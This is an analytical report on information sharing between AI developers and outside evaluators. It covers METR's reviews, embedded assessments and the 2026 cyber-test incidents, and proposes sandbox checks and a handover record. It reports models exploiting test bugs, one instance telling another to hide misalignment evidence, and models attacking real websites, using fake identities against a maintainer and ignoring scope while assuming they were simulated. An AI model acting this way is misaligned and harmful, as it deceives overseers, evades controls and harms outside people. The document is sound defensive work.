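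METR therefore sent OpenAI a new "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. The exact questions are not public. Sato wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some further details, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

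METR still had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how it trained the model, because someone who can only query a model cannot inspect its training. Such an account can be wrong even when the developer answers in good faith. Later in 2025, METR's request for details led Anthropic to correct its first answer about training pressure on a model's reasoning. This suggests that evaluators should ask what evidence supports an assurance, as well as whether the developer will give one.

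The exchange over GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is better documented. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied: the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for outside evaluators, and updated answers to key claims from an earlier risk questionnaire. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and incidents from its internal use of the model, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reported that, in internal use, the model tried to deceive or get around restrictions at a higher rate.

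An evaluator should have this information before it builds a test environment, particularly if several instances of the model will run together. METR does not say when OpenAI shared the incidents, so readers cannot tell from its account whether they influenced the setup.

In its own testing, METR struggled to estimate the model's "time horizon" because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected the model exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods at a higher rate than it had for any public model evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR considered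 none of these figures robust.

METR nevertheless judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and the benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's information filled a gap left by METR's tests, but relying on it made the conclusion less independent.

METR saw the incident reports as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to disclose it. It also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release could not show whether such a model behaved better or only hid its faults, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

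OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review, and that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidentiality and intellectual property. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Under terms like these, a developer that shares more information with an evaluator may be able to block more of the final report. One remedy is to agree before testing that the evaluator may always publish its overall judgement and state that supporting evidence is missing.

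### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and can look for some of the answers themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. Each safety case is made up of specific claims, which should state the risks and conditions they cover, their assumptions and their limits. If OpenAI shared these claims before a test, evaluators would know which assumptions to challenge and which conditions their test environment might not meet.

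OpenAI's other areas for assessment are safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises the principles. Among other things, they call for clearly agreed assessment questions, competent and independent evaluators, and access in proportion to the work, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Developers would have time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could request redactions.

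A pilot that summer had already tested deeper access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, whereas METR had been able to describe the redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

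On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each needs, the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can talk to the staff responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

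If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Critics compared the evaluators' terms with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the evaluators had narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but argued that it did not meet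 Altman's commitment.

The limit on staff contact is the most important of these for safety warnings. Documents contain what their writers thought worth recording, and an evaluator can request only those it has reason to think exist. An employee can volunteer something the evaluator would never have asked about. Requiring employees to go through the company could discourage those whose managers have dismissed their concerns. Developers do have a reason for caution. CNA notes that they fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. A confidential channel for safety concerns alone, with a record that OpenAI could audit later, would address part of that fear without alerting a manager to each conversation.

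Apollo's terms for publishing what OpenAI employees tell it are more balanced. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo may use this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

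### Briefed and blind testing

Some evaluators already work without a briefing. METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in 2025 without the company's involvement. Evaluators of an unreleased model need some cooperation from the developer, but they could still ask not to see the developer's findings until they have their own.

A briefing can influence what an evaluator looks for and finds. OpenAI gave GPT-5 evaluators "select evaluation results" to illustrate the improvements it was seeing. An evaluator who knows the developer's score might keep adjusting a test that gives a lower score until the two match. A detailed account of known problems may also draw attention away from others. The Frontier Model Forum writes that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one party knew the other's conclusion in advance.

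Blind testing, in which evaluators aren't warned about a behaviour, is much harder to justify when that behaviour could cause damage. If a model tried to get around network restrictions as often as Mythos Preview did in training, a blind test of 200 independent runs would have about a 10% chance of including an attempt. With 5,000 runs, the chance would be about 92%. Evaluators running the small test would probably miss the behaviour, and those running the large one would probably discover it when the model tried to get around the restrictions.

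A developer can avoid much of the conflict by sharing information in two stages. Before the evaluator builds its test environment, the developer would describe the exact model version, which safeguards are off, the highest capability anyone has observed, and every known way the model has exceeded its permissions, including how often each happened and what triggered it, where available. The developer would withhold its own scores on similar tests, its predictions and its explanations until the evaluator had recorded its first results. The evaluator could then investigate any differences between its findings and the developer's, and run more tests. The second stage has a partial precedent. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

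The two kinds of information sometimes overlap. An evaluator who learns that a model searches for credentials can prepare for it, but can no longer discover the behaviour independently. A large evaluator could warn the engineers who build the environment but not the people who design and score the tests. A small team usually cannot split the work this way, and should accept the loss of independence. Charnock and colleagues support wider disclosure with arguments and examples, not an experiment comparing briefed and unbriefed teams. The size of that loss is therefore unknown.

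Short deadlines affect the second stage more than the first. An evaluator with 72 hours may have to report before it can compare its results with the developer's or rerun any tests. The first message must therefore contain everything the evaluator needs to run the model safely.

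## Communication failures in the 2026 cyber-test incidents

In 2026, AI models acted against real people and organisations during two sets of cyber tests. Irregular built the environments for one set, and these should have been cut off from the internet. AISI ran the other set itself and deliberately left internet access open. Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI have all published accounts of what went wrong. All four wrote after the event and had reputations to protect, so their explanations should be read with some caution.

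### The environments Irregular built

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six runs led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same company.

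In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic attributes all four incidents to environments from one partner. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* identifies that partner as Irregular.

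In each run, the model had a capture-the-flag task against a fictional company. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. A model that came across a real company's server therefore had reason to believe the server was part of the simulation, and had no instruction to leave it alone.

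The false statement seems to have affected some models and the missing scope others. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the four related runs, found a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company's website was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the names matched. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident also never described its surroundings as simulated, and assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise. A clear list of permitted systems would have contradicted both models' assumptions.

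Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, by contrast, repeatedly reasoned that the internet they were using must be a simulation. Anthropic's false statement is a more plausible cause here, but probably not enough on its own. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the false statement alone cannot explain the change.

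Other faults in the setup left two of the models without a target. The research model's target machine shut down partway through the task because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish, and used a command to end the task. The command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. These attempts were signs that something was wrong, but they appeared only in a transcript that nobody was reading at the time.

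### Who thought the connection was closed

Anthropic attributes the false statement in its prompts both to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until late July. These explanations are hard to reconcile. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different beliefs about whether the environment was online. For example, Irregular might have known that it was and assumed that Anthropic knew too. If neither company knew, they both held the same mistaken belief.

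Irregular describes internet access as "unintentionally made available", which suggests that its own staff thought the connection was closed. But it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it wants better documentation of each test's setup to avoid "future misunderstandings". It does not explain who was responsible for closing the connection or what it had told its customers.

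OpenAI's models also attacked a real website from an Irregular environment. OpenAI (2026) writes that the tests should have been isolated from the internet but that a misconfiguration in the testing environment left them connected, and does not mention a misunderstanding. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but OpenAI does not specify who wrote those instructions. If Irregular did, its staff presumably believed the statement. If OpenAI did, two customers had made the same false statement about Irregular's environments, most likely because both had relied on the same description from Irregular. None of the three companies quotes such a description, or any other message or setup document from before the tests.

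The phrase "no internet access" may have caused some of the confusion, because it can be true of only some of the machines in a test. In the research model's run, the connection ran through the target machines, so someone at Anthropic could have checked the machine where the model started, found no connection, and honestly written that the model was offline. This would not explain the Opus 4.7 runs, where the model's own container had direct internet access.

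The accounts also differ on the scope of the instructions. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and internal addresses, and that models went after the real website "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic stresses that nothing in the prompts marked any system as off-limits. Both can be accurate, since giving a model the target's addresses does not forbid it from going after other systems. Irregular's account puts more of the blame on the models, while Anthropic's puts more on the instructions.

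Irregular and Anthropic do not agree on how many tests had the problem. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge. Irregular published its account on 14 August, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, so it came out before Anthropic disclosed the January incident. Irregular may mean that one underlying flaw affected several tests, but a customer who read only its post might conclude that disabling one scenario had fixed the problem.

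Zack Korman, the chief executive of an AI security company, called Irregular's post "full of excuses", according to The Record. In its own post, Anthropic is more candid about its mistakes but equally vague about who believed what.

Whether Irregular knew that the environment was online affects what would have prevented the incidents. If Irregular knew and Anthropic did not, a one-page description of the setup would have exposed the disagreement before the first run. If neither knew, the two companies could have agreed on every line of that description and still been wrong. To find the mistake, someone would have had to try to reach the internet from each machine. All three companies describe the access as unintended, which makes a shared mistake somewhat more likely, though it is also the least awkward explanation for everyone.

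METR may be able to find out more. Its agreement with Anthropic, which has an initial term of eight weeks, gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Anthropic does not mention access to Irregular's staff, who know best what Irregular assumed. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident. In late October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that METR's independent review was still to come.

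### AISI's test with the internet on

AISI's test began on 25 July and ended three days later, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one and ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

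Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one long run, so the total can be misleading. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models is large, but it is based on few runs.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access so that the models could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the models from AISI's other systems but did not protect anyone outside AISI. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he found the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI replies, in effect, that such settings had been common practice in the field. But it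 also reports that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it lacked them only in the kind of test that most encourages a model to attack other systems.

AISI had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had little need for a developer to tell it about those advances, because its own testers had reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview could finish a simulated network that the previous version could not. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before AISI's test began. However, internet access was the default in AISI's cyber tests, so nobody had to justify it again when a more capable model arrived. More information from Anthropic would have helped only if it had prompted someone to reconsider that default.

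The limits in the prompt were also incomplete. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope, which was more than the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. But AISI had not told the models how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

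A human security tester would probably have understood that anything outside the named networks was off-limits. The models' instructions were more ambiguous, because AISI had given them internet access without explaining which uses of it would count as attacking someone. Opening an account on a public website, for instance, could be an ordinary part of obtaining a tool or the first step in deceiving the site's users.

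Some of the prompts mistakenly marked as off-limits a network that the model needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 received these flawed instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of them. These are not the same 10 runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet. This is some of the best evidence that stating a boundary would not have been enough, though it is a harsh test of obedience because the model could succeed only by breaking the rule. AISI adds that the mistake does not fully explain what happened on the internet, because the models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

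### What AISI knew about Mythos 5

Before AISI's test, Anthropic's system cards had warned of recklessness in Mythos 5 and of bypass attempts by Mythos Preview when it lacked the access a task required. AISI's faulty prompts created a similar situation. An evaluator could have turned these warnings into rules for the test, such as a ban on contacting anyone outside it.

AISI does not appear to have done so, since it writes that it had not thought explicit limits necessary. The reason is unclear. Its staff may have read the cards and expected milder behaviour, or the people who wrote the prompts may never have seen them. Anthropic may also have given AISI a fuller warning in private. Neither AISI's incident report nor OpenAI's account describes what either developer had told AISI about the models' behaviour, so there is no basis for concluding that Anthropic failed to brief AISI or that AISI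 ignored a briefing.

Both developers had previously briefed AISI in confidence about their safeguards, so they had a channel for such a warning. OpenAI does not mention whether it told AISI, as it had told METR, about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in internal use. Anthropic identified its first three incidents in Irregular's environments on 24 July, one day before AISI's test began. Neither Anthropic's nor AISI's report on its own incidents mentions whether Anthropic told AISI about these incidents before 28 July.

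A briefing based on Anthropic's pre-release tests would also have had limits. Anthropic had never tested Mythos 5 on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so its tests gave it no reason to predict a long campaign to deceive strangers. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

### Whether clearer information would have stopped the models

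In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt clearly explaining the scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. It later ran related experiments in which researchers took the record of an incident, changed the information available to the model at a chosen point, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the systems were real | No significant change in behaviour |
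| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | No attempts by the original route, though in 22% of cases the model looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of cases |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of cases |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the real site in about 67% of cases, against 69% without the record |
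| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23% of cases, almost always only to read pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Did not act |
| Research model | Permission to end a task that had become impossible | Always gave up within four turns of learning that its target was down |

Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no authorisation stopped most of the harm. More proof that the company was real changed little, because the model had already identified it as real. This supports Anthropic's initial view that a proper scope statement could have prevented the four runs against that company. The research model's result also suggests that a working way to give up would be a simple remedy. That model stopped by itself in the original incident, but when Anthropic replayed the same moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5%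 of cases.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, technical signs that the environment was real raised the share of cases in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. An evaluator who made the environment more obviously real might therefore have seen the model express more concern but carry out the same attack.

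The reminder's fading effect matters because the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. If a reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, one line at the start of the prompt may do little hundreds of turns later. But Anthropic did not test that directly. It inserted the reminder when the model was already close to a harmful action, and a rule in the original prompt might have kept the model from getting that close.

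Other results are less encouraging. In the simulation where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, the tasks did state the scope, but the only solution was outside it. The rate is probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment, because Anthropic's automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, but the model still usually went outside the scope it had been given.

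*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. AISI also edited the summary from which the model continued its work to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

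This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement about the host ended attempts by the original route. The results may differ partly because Anthropic put the statement in the latest output the model had seen, while AISI put the information in a summary of earlier work. The reminder experiment suggests that Mythos 5 responds much more to recent text. The scenarios and wording also differed, so this is only a guess.

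No account of AISI's test mentions a false claim that the models were offline, yet Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. In the Irregular incidents, correcting Anthropic's prompt might therefore have removed one reason for that conclusion without removing the model's tendency to reach it.

All of these experiments share a weakness. The researchers let the model act only in simulations or short continuations of old records, so the model was correct whenever it concluded that it was not affecting anyone real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right for anyone planning a test, because Mythos 5 justified its behaviour by saying it was in a simulation when it was not.

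Better communication between people could have helped more in the Irregular case, because a person who learned that the connection was open could have closed it. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Closing the connection would have worked for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, regardless of how either model interpreted its surroundings.

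AISI already knew about the internet connection, so it would have needed a reason to restrict it. A specific warning that described the conditions under which Mythos 5 became reckless might have given AISI that reason. AISI had opened the connection mainly so that the models could download tools, which did not require the ability to create accounts on public websites or message strangers.

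## Checks before a model is handed over for testing

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August 2026 the tests had resumed, and Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices cover isolation, a trial of the test environment, whether the task can be solved, scope, and live monitoring. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

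The practices apply when a partner runs cyber tests in its own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or with its own agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It does not say what happens to a partner that ignores them, but it could presumably stop giving that partner models.

### The five checks

By default, a cyber test should run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the interface used to run the model. The keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants someone to verify this before every evaluation. It does not say who, though normally only the evaluator can, because the evaluator controls the machines. Anthropic does not ask for a written result. A useful one would list every machine, including the targets, with the outside connections someone tried from each and when they tried them. It would have exposed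 the open connection in Irregular's environments.

Configuration faults are probably common. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its own recent tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Next, the evaluator should have the model analyse the sandbox's configuration for ways out and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The trial can reveal an unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used to leave a sealed sandbox in July. It is less suited to finding a connection left open by mistake. If the outer sandbox blocks all traffic, an open connection in the inner one may look closed, so the evaluator should also record what the outer sandbox blocked.

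Anthropic recommends a long trial because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary practice runs would have less than a 10% chance of producing an incident. A model trying to get out should find a way much sooner. Even so, a long trial is hard to fit into Irregular's usual turnaround of two or three days.

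The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution, since an impossible task makes a model more likely to leave the permitted scope. Anthropic asks only that a task be "solvable in principle". AISI is adding stricter checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. In some of AISI's prompts, a network needed for the solution was off-limits. An engineer who checked the simulated network without reading the prompt would have found a solution and approved the task.

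A task must also stay solvable until the run ends. In one of the Irregular runs, the target was set to shut down after 24 hours, so a check at the start would have found nothing wrong. The evaluator should therefore record the intended solution, the exact prompt the checker used, and how long the target will stay up.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, including what is out of scope. Either company may write the prompt, so someone at the other company should compare its exact text with the real environment. That comparison could expose a false statement about the network or a rule that blocks the only solution.

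During the run, a monitor should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope of the test, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The evaluator operates the monitor but depends on the developer for access to the model's reasoning. The monitor also needs a description of the scope, because even permitted actions in a cyber test look like attacks, and Irregular says existing tools flag most of them.

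Monitoring can catch mistakes that earlier checks missed. In the Irregular runs, models that were supposed to be offline reached public websites, and a monitor that had the prompt could have flagged the contradiction. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Why boundaries should be instructions

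Anthropic asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment, so a configuration error can make it false without anyone noticing. If a model then reaches a website despite being told it is offline, it may conclude that the site is simulated, as Mythos 5 and the unreleased research model did.

The instruction remains valid whether or not the connection is open. It also covers what the model should do if it finds a connection, and it gives the monitor a rule to enforce.

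Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct comparison of the two wordings. The closest evidence comes from its replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, in which a note prohibiting access worked far better than more proof that the company was real.

Instructions can fail too. Mythos 5 usually attacked the forbidden network when AISI's faulty prompts left it no permitted solution. A ban on using the internet might also suggest to a model that there is a connection to find. Changing the wording is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot replace checking that the connection is closed.

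### What the developer has to disclose

Almost all of Anthropic's published practices are duties for the evaluator. Anthropic's main role is to help decide whether a test that needs internet access can go ahead, which depends on whether the two sides can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. Anthropic has not committed to telling evaluators which safeguards are off or how the model has misbehaved before. It may tell them privately, but an evaluator could follow every published practice and still lack this information.

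OpenAI, Irregular and AISI announced their own changes in August.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, exceptions worked out with evaluators | Reviewing how it assesses requests | New setup protocols | Staff must actively justify it |
| Task and scope | Task solvable, scope in every prompt | Reviewing how it agrees scope | Setup and assumptions agreed with customers | Task solvable by the intended route |
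| Monitoring | Live, ends a run that leaves its scope | Reviewing what it expects | More manual review | Live, able to flag or block actions |
| Model's known behaviours | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Status when announced | In use | Under review | Partly planned | Being introduced |

OpenAI's review has the widest coverage, but OpenAI announced only a list of topics and does not appear to have published the outcome. The topics include how to identify higher-risk tests, how evaluators should handle credentials, when a test must stop, whom to notify about an incident, and how OpenAI assesses requests for lowered safeguards. That assessment would be a natural point to state in writing exactly which safeguards are off. The embedded-assessment programme OpenAI began in November has protocols for scoping and for a secure on-site environment, but they are for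 evaluators working inside OpenAI and may not help a company that runs the model on its own machines.

Irregular's plan to agree each test's setup with its customers most directly addresses the misunderstanding Anthropic described. Irregular is also setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. It wants to recheck test environments before each run, partly because anyone can register a website under a fictional company's name after the test's designers have checked the name.

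AISI's changes are more concrete, but they concern its own work. It is building fine-grained network controls into its simulated networks and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It doesn't mention asking developers for more information before a test.

### Guidance from institutes and governments

In August OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks, but it does not seem to have published any account of such a meeting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Irregular's promised white paper on safe cyber testing does not appear to be out yet.

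Outside evaluators still lack uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The passage on known vulnerabilities in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard probably comes closer to requiring a warning than any other evaluators' standard. But it is only a recommendation, and it concerns weaknesses in safeguards, which are different from a model's tendency to search for credentials.

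In July 2026, ten governments and the institutes that represent them completed more detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It covers tests that software can score automatically, but largely does not cover the kind of test that went wrong. *Best Practice* leaves out propensity tests and refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents, including how to configure a sandbox.

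Several of the recommendations would still help. Evaluators should record the model version and whether safeguards are on or off, with a reason for the choice. They should do small runs to check that everything works before starting the full test. They should also turn off internet access unless it is essential, a recommendation meant mainly to stop models from looking up the answers.

The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean the evaluators have a degraded version of the model. This check is useful, but it conflicts with withholding the developer's scores from evaluators until they have their own. Someone outside the evaluation team could make the comparison instead.

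All of these recommendations are for evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a companion piece by Canada's institute about sharing information, but that too concerns what evaluators should disclose. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before a run and a defined security boundary for each agent, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

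The agencies also recommend limiting network access to approved addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. This is a reasonable compromise between blocking network access and leaving it open, since a test that needs to download tools may need only a few addresses.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems. They should use AI for these tests only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The same condition applies to the trial escape Anthropic recommends. The agencies want developers and evaluators to share lessons with each other, but they list this under reporting, as a step for handling incidents.

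None of these published practices appears to require a developer to state a model's known propensities and safeguard settings before testing begins, so the evaluator has to ask about them.

### A sample handover record

A written record would give the evaluator a standard way to ask. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records companies keep when they change live software. Months later, a customer could use it to find out whether its own test had run on a faulty setup. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of runs with internet access, and such receipts might have helped find them. If the two companies complete the record before the test, they may also prevent the fault.

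The record below is an illustration for a capture-the-flag test, and all its entries are fictional.

| Field | Who completes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | Model X, checkpoint of 3 May. A new checkpoint needs a new record. |
| Safeguards off | Developer | Cyber classifiers off. Model still has its training to refuse harmful requests. |
| Known behaviours | Developer | Searched for credentials in 4 of 2,000 internal runs, mostly when it lacked access the task required. |
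| Internet, as stated | Each company separately | Developer: no access. Evaluator: no access. |
| Internet, as verified | An engineer who did not build the environment | 5 May, 09:10. Starting machine: closed. Target machine 2: reached an outside address. Do not start. |
| Scope | Evaluator writes, developer checks | Attack only the three listed machines. Do not access the internet or contact anyone. Engineer solved the task under these rules. Targets stay up for 72 hours. |
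| Stop conditions | Both | Any outside connection, any action against an unlisted machine, a target that goes down, or a failed monitor. |
| Contacts | Both | A named engineer on call at each company. Either can stop the run. |

In the Irregular case, the "as stated" field would have revealed the mismatch if the two companies believed different things about the connection, and the "as verified" field would have revealed it even if they shared a mistaken belief. The companies should therefore fill in the "as stated" field separately and run the connection test even when their answers agree.

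The record would have been a less reliable way to catch the fictional company whose name matched a real one. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the real domain was not widely known.

Someone has to keep the record current. A connection test is no longer good evidence once an engineer changes the network, and Irregular often varies the settings between experiments. For a large set of similar runs, the evaluator could keep one record and automatically repeat the connection test before each run. The two contacts should also go through the entries together before the first run, with the evaluator restating the main dangers in its own words, because a form can be complete even if the person running the test hasn't read it.

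### Evidence from hospital handoffs

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. The best evidence that a structured handover helps is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector, Srivastava et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014), a study of the I-PASS handover method. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the information.

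Nine hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced the programme for trainee paediatricians. Besides the mnemonic, it included training, a standard written document, and observation and feedback by senior doctors. The researchers compared six months before the programme with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Physicians classified suspected errors without knowing which period they came from.

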